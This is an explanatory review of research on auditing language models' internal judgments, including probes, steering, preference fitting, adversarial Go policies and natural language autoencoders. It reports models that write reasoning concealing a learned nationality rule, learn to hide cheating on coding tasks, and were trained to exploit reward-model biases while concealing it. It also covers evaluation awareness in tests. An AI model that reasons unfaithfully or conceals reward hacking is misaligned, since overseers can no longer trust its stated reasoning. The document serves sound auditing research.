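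Many flips were less coherent than these cases, which look like reasoning in support of a fixed answer. Cox and colleagues used a language model to judge a random sample of 200 flipped answers, and it labeled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Steering strong enough to damage the steered model's reasoning in general could produce the same result. The researchers also steered the tokens of the final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

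The probe directions may represent concepts more general than "yes" or "no". When Cox and colleagues passed them through the output layer, some of the highest-ranked words named such concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The directions would then be closer to a stored judgment about plausibility that the model applies to many sentences than to a stored answer for each one.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

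Even reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer, may decide before they start reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on whether to call a software tool or reply without one. On both benchmarks, a probe predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9. Its accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Its predictions from before and after the reasoning agreed over 80% of the time, but the reasoning may have changed some of the decisions.

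Steering along the difference between the average "tool" and "no tool" activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it writes that the user may want the song played and sets the volume to 100. On one benchmark, steering towards a tool call changed 62 of this model's 100 decisions. Two language models used as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of these changes, and in 53 they found that the model had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

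The same test suggests that reasoning can strengthen an early tendency toward a decision. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, equally strong steering changed only 29% of decisions, less than half as many as with reasoning. Reasoning shouldn't have made this much difference if it merely justified a decision already made. The researchers steered throughout the response, so the effect may have built up as each biased sentence influenced the next.

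Cox and colleagues had little success steering a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and their probes were much less accurate on it, except for anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models work out their answers mostly in the chain of thought. But the failure could also be technical. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering tests because they thought its architecture, which divides the work among separate expert subnetworks, required a different method. The task may matter too, since the prompt often makes it clear whether a suitable tool is available.

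### How much the written reasoning changes

A more direct way to find a model's early answer is to make it answer before it reasons. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this with a 32-billion-weight model trained to forecast events, by inserting an empty reasoning section into its response. On 67% of test questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model usually gave after reasoning. The model's stated confidence was also much the same either way, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

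Reasoning helped little even when the model was unsure. The researchers divided 302 questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over different immediate answers. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the most certain third, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the least certain third. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidates. More reasoning can't supply information the model doesn't have, so forecasting may understate how much reasoning helps on other tasks. On grade-school arithmetic, for example, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that a small Llama model scored 30% when trained to answer at once and 59% when trained to write out its steps.

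Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast, using a smaller version of the model. In 460 cases, removing a single article from the prompt changed the forecast probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs. They measured change by the overlap in words and characters, so they could have missed a short but important difference. When they added a misleading article instead, the model usually treated it as true and cited it. It used the article without mentioning it on only 12 of 489 questions.

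*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and its results depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions that mainly require recall, probes could read the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult science questions, the paper found evidence of genuine reasoning. The models backtracked or had sudden insights almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the preferred answer.

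Decisions about actions can also change several times. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the preferred action switched six times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. The prompt alone made some actions more likely than others, so a model can have an early preference and still decide later. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) similarly found that precise plans extend only a short way into the chain of thought.

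Some tests can make a model's answer look fixed before it is. If a model always chooses its most likely next token, restarting it at any point in its own reasoning will reproduce the rest of the text and the same answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that this follows from the deterministic procedure and isn't evidence of an early decision. A better test compares the probabilities of the possible answers at each point.

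Another approach is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer suffers. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced an error into one step, removed all the later steps, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer:

$$\text{loss of preference} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100\%.$$

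Here $m$ is the score of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring alternative, scaled so that different models are comparable. On a set of logic problems, the average loss was 84% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 2 9B it was −52%, so its preference for the correct answer grew when the reasoning was wrong. Gemma solved 99% of these problems, so its accuracy alone would not have shown that it didn't rely on the written steps. Some of Llama's loss may come from removing the later steps, which could have lowered $m$ even without the error.

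Deciding on an answer early isn't necessarily a fault. Cox and colleagues argue that when a model is already confident and has limited time, working everything out again would be wasteful. Returning to a confident first answer may also be safer than following an argument that contains a mistake. But a model may also return to a first answer that is wrong.

### Reasoning left over from reinforcement learning

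Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for its final answer, so the written reasoning doesn't have to mention a rule the model has learned. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a preliminary experiment in which researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B to assess loan applications by writing out its reasoning and then making a recommendation. The reward followed a hidden rule: approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model had learned the rule after about 150 training steps, and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

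The model never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 44% of its responses (43% before training), usually while summarizing the application. But nationality affected the arguments it wrote. In two applications that were identical except for nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian but described a relatively high risk of default for the American.

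The researchers then tested whether these arguments influenced the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. This suggests that in most cases the learned rule acted through the written reasoning, by shaping an argument that led to the required recommendation but left out the reason for it.

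Training reinforces the text that precedes a rewarded answer, whether or not that text helped produce it. The researchers saw signs of this when they tried other hidden rules, based on attributes such as age or income. After training, the model usually cited the relevant attribute more often if citing it had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and less often if citing it had tended to accompany wrong ones.

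A model can also keep writing out reasoning that it no longer needs to reach its answer. In an informal follow-up, the trained loan model gave similar recommendations when it had to answer without writing any out. This is compatible with the 85% result, because the weights can link nationality directly to a recommendation while the model still follows a written argument when there is one.

The loan rule is simple enough to apply in a single forward pass, and the model's earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. More complicated strategies may be harder to leave out of the reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models usually described their plans openly when they learned to cheat on coding tasks. When training also penalized those descriptions, the models could learn to cheat without writing about it.

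The loan rule becomes obvious when an auditor changes only the nationality on an application and compares the recommendations. Reading the responses one by one would not have revealed it, since each gives a plausible financial reason.

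## Inferring a policy's judgments from its choices

An auditor can change one consideration at a time, as in the loan experiment, to see whether that consideration affects a policy's choices. With enough choices, the auditor can also estimate how heavily the policy weighs each consideration. The method requires only the policy's answers, so it works even when developers keep the network private. Its main weakness is that quite different judgments can lead to the same choices.

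### Fitting weights to choices

Suppose a language model recommends one of two flats to a user. The auditor scores each flat on considerations such as price and commute, with higher scores for better flats. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the scores of flats A and B on consideration $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight the model gives it. The usual assumption is that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

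These weights summarize the model's choices and are separate from the weights inside its network.

When two flats differ only by one unit in price, the model picks the cheaper one 73% of the time, so the weight on price is $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. When they differ only by one unit in commute, it picks the one with the shorter commute 88% of the time, which gives a weight of about 2. The auditor then has the model choose between a flat that is one unit better on price and another that is one unit better on commute. The weighted difference is $2 - 1 = 1$ in favour of the flat with the shorter commute, so the model should pick that flat 73% of the time.

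If it wins only 50% of the time, simple weighing doesn't describe how the model chooses. The model might pick at random whenever the two considerations conflict, or it might give less weight to the commute when the rent is higher. Testing larger differences can separate these explanations, because a model that picks at random in every conflict will stay at 50% even when one flat has a far better commute. An average of 50% can also result from a consideration the auditor left out. For example, the model might always choose by price for students and by commute for parents.

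Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. If a unit of price is €100 a month and a unit of commute is ten minutes, the model in the example treats ten minutes as worth about €200 a month. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates such rates, which economists call willingness to pay, from the choices of several language models. All the models still showed some bias towards an option's position when the researchers swapped the order of the alternatives. Smaller models had a stronger bias, and the researchers could not fit weights to those models' choices.

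An order bias can look like a judgment. Suppose the model picks the cheaper flat 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log odds are 1 and 0, so the weight on price is their average, 0.5. The preference for whichever flat comes first also has a weight of 0.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes checking for this bias directly by giving the same alternative two labels. An unbiased model should give each label half the probability. The paper also measures how much probability falls on the offered answers.

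Forcing a model to choose can hide indifference or uncertainty, so *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models respond to moral dilemmas by saying that both actions are equal or that it depends. It ranks preferences using only the decisive answers and reports the share of neutral answers separately.

### Utilities for hundreds of outcomes

Many outcomes don't have a short list of attributes to score. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead gave each outcome its own utility, a number for how strongly a model favours it. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

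Their model treats the utility of an outcome $x$ as a random quantity with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, drawn afresh for each comparison from a normal distribution. If $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, a model should prefer $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. Because each outcome has its own variance, the method can describe a model that is consistent about some outcomes and erratic about others.

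These utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

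They also estimated exchange rates between goods. For $N$ units of a good $X$, they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and calculated how many units of one good have the same utility as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright, which is a reason for caution about asking models to state their own weights.

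A consistent exchange rate between lives would be a disturbing stored judgment. But the estimated rate depends on the fitted curves and on how the model understood the question. The prompt presents each option as an observation about the world and asks the model which implied state of the world it prefers. The model's choice could therefore reflect what an observation suggests about the rest of the world as well as the lives it mentions.

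### Whether the utilities extend to new cases

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. The researchers then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

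High accuracy of this kind shows that a single ranking fits many comparisons among the same outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences extend to altered versions of an outcome. They took statements from the 2025 study and had a language model write weaker and stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven. A ladder might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another language model.

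They compared each version with each of 30 other statements 20 times. As the versions on a ladder improve, the model should choose them over a given statement at least as often as before. The table gives the share of ladder-and-statement combinations in which the rate of choosing the ladder's version never fell.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
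| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of these preferences. Their criterion is strict, as they acknowledge, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps independently had a 90% chance of going the right way, only 53% of the combinations would pass. So the scores are compatible with preferences that are orderly most of the time. The criterion is also lenient in one way, because a model that always answered "A" would pass with a 50% win rate at every level.

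The comparison between conditions is more informative than the absolute scores. The largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one both with and without reasoning, but reasoning made all three models more consistent. A model's immediate answers may therefore express its judgments less reliably than its answers after reasoning, and weights fitted to one kind of answer may not describe the other.

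### Different judgments behind the same choices

Even perfectly consistent choices may not reveal the judgments behind them. Suppose that in the auditor's data, the flats with a short commute are exactly the flats with a lift. The choices then depend only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 2 for the commute and 0 for the lift fit as well as 0 and 2, or 3 and −1. The last pair would mean that a lift counts against a flat. More data of the same kind would not separate the weights, but the auditor can test the model on descriptions of flats with a short commute and no lift. This works only for considerations the auditor has thought of.

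Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study machines that learn what people want by watching them, and describe a problem that no choice of test cases can solve. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which measures how good each action is in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$. Even an observer who knows the whole policy still has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

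For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and output that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit every policy:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
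- The agent has the opposite reward function and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The last pair is an example of a general reversal. Write $-p$ for the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and an agent that wants the opposite and pursues it perversely behaves in exactly the same way. If Samuel had reversed the sign of every term in his checkers program's score and also swapped the choices of highest and lowest score in the search, the program would have played as before.

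Choosing the simplest explanation probably wouldn't pick out the sensible account of someone's goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs above are barely more complex than that minimum. A sensible account contains more information, so it should be more complex than they are. Its reversed version is about as complex as the original. These results are partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the sensible account.

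All these pairs predict the same choices, so the ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to correct the policy's mistakes or act on its goals, not just predict what it will do. Leela's queen retreat fits a player who wants to win but overestimates danger, and also one who values safety for its own sake. The rules of chess set the goal, so the retreat counts as a mistake, but there is no such standard for judging a language model's choice between two flats.

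Additional assumptions can narrow the possibilities:

- *Noisy rationality.* Ziebart and colleagues (2008) assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. With two options, this is the formula used for the flats. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that it describes human behaviour in several data sets fairly well, but systematic mistakes mislead it, because it treats a repeated mistake as a preference.
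- *Known biases.* Evans and colleagues (2015) model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. This helps only with biases the researcher has included.
- *Limited computation.* Griffiths and colleagues (2015) study people as making good use of limited thinking time, which could explain many apparent mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

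Armstrong and Mindermann argue for explicit "normative assumptions" about which goals and decision procedures are reasonable. They point out that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Their argument concerns only behaviour, but a network's activations and weights may provide further evidence.

### Teaching the model a small new task

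An auditor can also teach a model a new task from a few examples and see how it handles other cases. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule the model learns is some evidence of what it had already learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to test whether a network trained on planetary orbits had learned the law of gravity.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to

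$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should have learned the task easily, but its force predictions were poor.

The researchers repeated the test on a larger scale and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

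A test on the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn to group together boards that allow the same next moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next move from the moves so far, and the models' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers trained one model further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

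*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which tokens were close together in space. It learned only a rough map of positions, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on plain numerical coordinates, with noise added for stability, and varied how many earlier positions each network could use.

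With 100 earlier positions, probes could read the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes could read the force better than the shape, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. The network that relied on ellipses made better long-range predictions. So a network can predict orbits accurately from a general rule that is not the law of gravity, and details of the training setup affect which rule it learns. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data and did not repeat the test of learning a new task, so their networks might still fail to apply the force they represent.

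The same approach could help distinguish a stored judgment from a set of separate heuristics. If a model uses one weight on price in its advice about both flats and holidays, training it to give less weight to the price of flats should also change its advice on holidays. But further training alters the network, so the result depends on how the network learns as well as on what it had stored.

### Searching for failures in Go

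A judgment can be right in nearly every situation that normally comes up and badly wrong elsewhere. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the weights. The first successful adversary took 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000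 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the corrected version of KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate is enough to play much better than any human. Against the original version, it won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but examining ten million positions took over an hour per move.

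The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounding and capturing the group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

People can use the same strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used such attacks against several other leading programs.

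KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The new network won all 50 test games against the original adversary while examining only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new network when that network examined 4,096 positions per move. The adversary still won by capturing a ring of stones.

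In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on many more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. Finally, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. Newly trained adversaries beat all three.

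| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
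| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The developers added positions from this attack and the ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but a new version of the ring attack still beat the May 2024 network.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, but its win rate fell to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Each defender also learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, at least when it could search a little. This skill did not carry over well to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, although people find all these versions about equally easy to defend against.

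The result for the vision transformer counts against a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the usual type of network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may rarely have to defend such a group. If so, KataGo's way of judging safety would agree with a correct one in almost every position in ordinary games, and its choices in those games would not reveal the difference.

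The search for failures was productive partly because a Go game's result shows when the program has gone wrong. Automated auditing agents can search for unusual behaviour in language models, but someone has to decide which choices count as failures. Even in Go, finding the attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make full protection possible.

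## Reading judgments from a model's activations

When a policy's choices leave its judgments ambiguous, an auditor with access to the network can also examine the activations that produced each choice. The auditor first needs a way to tell what the activations represent. Because a stored judgment is a pattern across many inputs, a correct reading of the activations on one input is not enough to establish it.

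### Known and unknown chess concepts

The easiest concepts to look for are those that people can already measure. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues calculated the values of human concepts such as material balance, king safety and mobility in a large set of positions, often using Stockfish's scoring rules. They then trained linear probes to predict these values from AlphaZero's activations and measured the probes' accuracy on new positions. Repeating this at different depths in the network and stages of training showed where and when each concept appeared. Many became much easier to read during the first tens of thousands of training steps.

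The researchers also fitted a weighted sum of concepts to AlphaZero's value estimates, to estimate how much each concept counts. The relative weights of the pieces moved towards those in chess books, where a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine. Material explained the estimates early in training, while king safety and mobility became more important later. These weights are closer to stored judgments than the probes are, because they describe how the network weighs the concepts against each other. But the sum can include only concepts the researchers thought of.

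Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people might lack. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one that it rejected. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves along the two lines, the aim is to find a direction $v$, with few non-zero entries, for which

$$v \cdot z_t^+ > v \cdot z_t^- \quad\text{at every step } t.$$

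Many directions satisfy this by accident, so the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that expressed each candidate concept. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then agreed more often with the full version on other such positions. This test removed about 98% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that activations from human games could express just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could.

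Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they had learned the concepts. Each attempted only a few dozen puzzles, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions, so they may instead have learned to expect AlphaZero's general style of play.

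### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for a list of concepts by training a model to describe activations in English. Their method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation $h$ from one token and one layer, and writes a short explanation $z$. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of the original activation. Training lowers the average squared error

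$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer affects the reconstruction error only through the words it samples, so it is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller.

Untrained copies produce nonsense on this task, so both models first learned from examples. Claude Opus 4.5 summarized snippets of text. The verbalizer learned to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. After this stage, the pair typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. At 70%, the remaining error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average activation.

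In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of its activations at the end of that line already mentions a rabbit, the word that ends the next line. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", although only about half of the attempts worked cleanly. The explanation had therefore captured information that influences the next line.

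### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Suppose a verbalizer writes "the model is being cautious" whenever the model reads a contract. The reconstructor will learn to associate this phrase with legal text and rebuild the activation well, even if the model is not being cautious.

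Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the words' ordinary meaning. But these tests can't detect a consistent mistake. In the contract example, replacing "cautious" with "careful" or a French translation would work just as well.

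Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, linear probes classified the same activations better than the explanations did. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev interpreted the high retrieval score mostly as confirmation that the cycle works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

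The training signal may be part of the problem. The reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the activations that fit a text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that two explanations can therefore earn the same reward when they fit different sets of activations, if those sets have the same average. They instead trained the verbalizer with a model of the whole distribution of activations that fit a text. On three families of open models, this slowed the growth of false claims without making the explanations less useful.

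Some false claims are easy to catch because they are about the text the model was reading. For example, one explanation of a model's activations on a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

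Claims about the model's reasoning have no such text to check against, and their wording may come partly from the initial training. The instructions asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet, and its guesses set the pattern for later explanations. A claim about what an activation contains can also be correct even if the model never uses that information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explicitly separates whether a claim is correct from whether the model uses the information, and tests only whether the claim is correct.

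More training doesn't necessarily make the explanations more useful to an auditor. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked results on several tests during training on Qwen3-8B. All of them improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction of the activations kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without writing out its steps. The researchers suggest that information about the method may help reconstruction less than the details that displace it.

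### What the explanations revealed in audits

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude models before releasing them, and its researchers checked several findings by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It replied in Russian to one message that mentioned vodka. The method's explanations referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

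In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this. Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

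Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also examines evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes it is being tested. The researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any explanation mentioned a test. The share of responses counted as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it was being tested. On one set of coding problems the share was 26%, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use.

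Nobody knows the true rate of evaluation awareness, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same for each. These results support comparisons between groups of prompts, but don't show that the percentages are reliable. In a blackmail scenario, the measure detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage.

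In the most demanding test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's developers had trained it on invented research about the biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training), then to exploit many of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% with other tools.

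The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had also learned the invented research. When an explanation mentions that research, the information may come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation. Such an explanation still helps show what the model has learned, but it is weaker evidence of what was active in a particular response. The choice of layer also mattered, because a verbalizer trained on a later layer named individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

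### Asking questions about activations

A natural language autoencoder reports whatever helps the reconstruction, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. An activation oracle takes a question as well as activations. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), *Activation Oracles*, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Each activation $v$ goes into a placeholder in the oracle's prompt, where the method scales it to the length of the activation $h$ already there and adds it:

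$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answers questions about hidden instructions to the model, such as what tone they require. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, it predicts the words just before or after the point in the text that the activations came from. The training activations all come from the original model, but an auditor can then use the oracle on fine-tuned versions of it.

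Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models correctly answered questions about that person roughly 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These rates are low, but the oracles did recover some information that was only in the weights.

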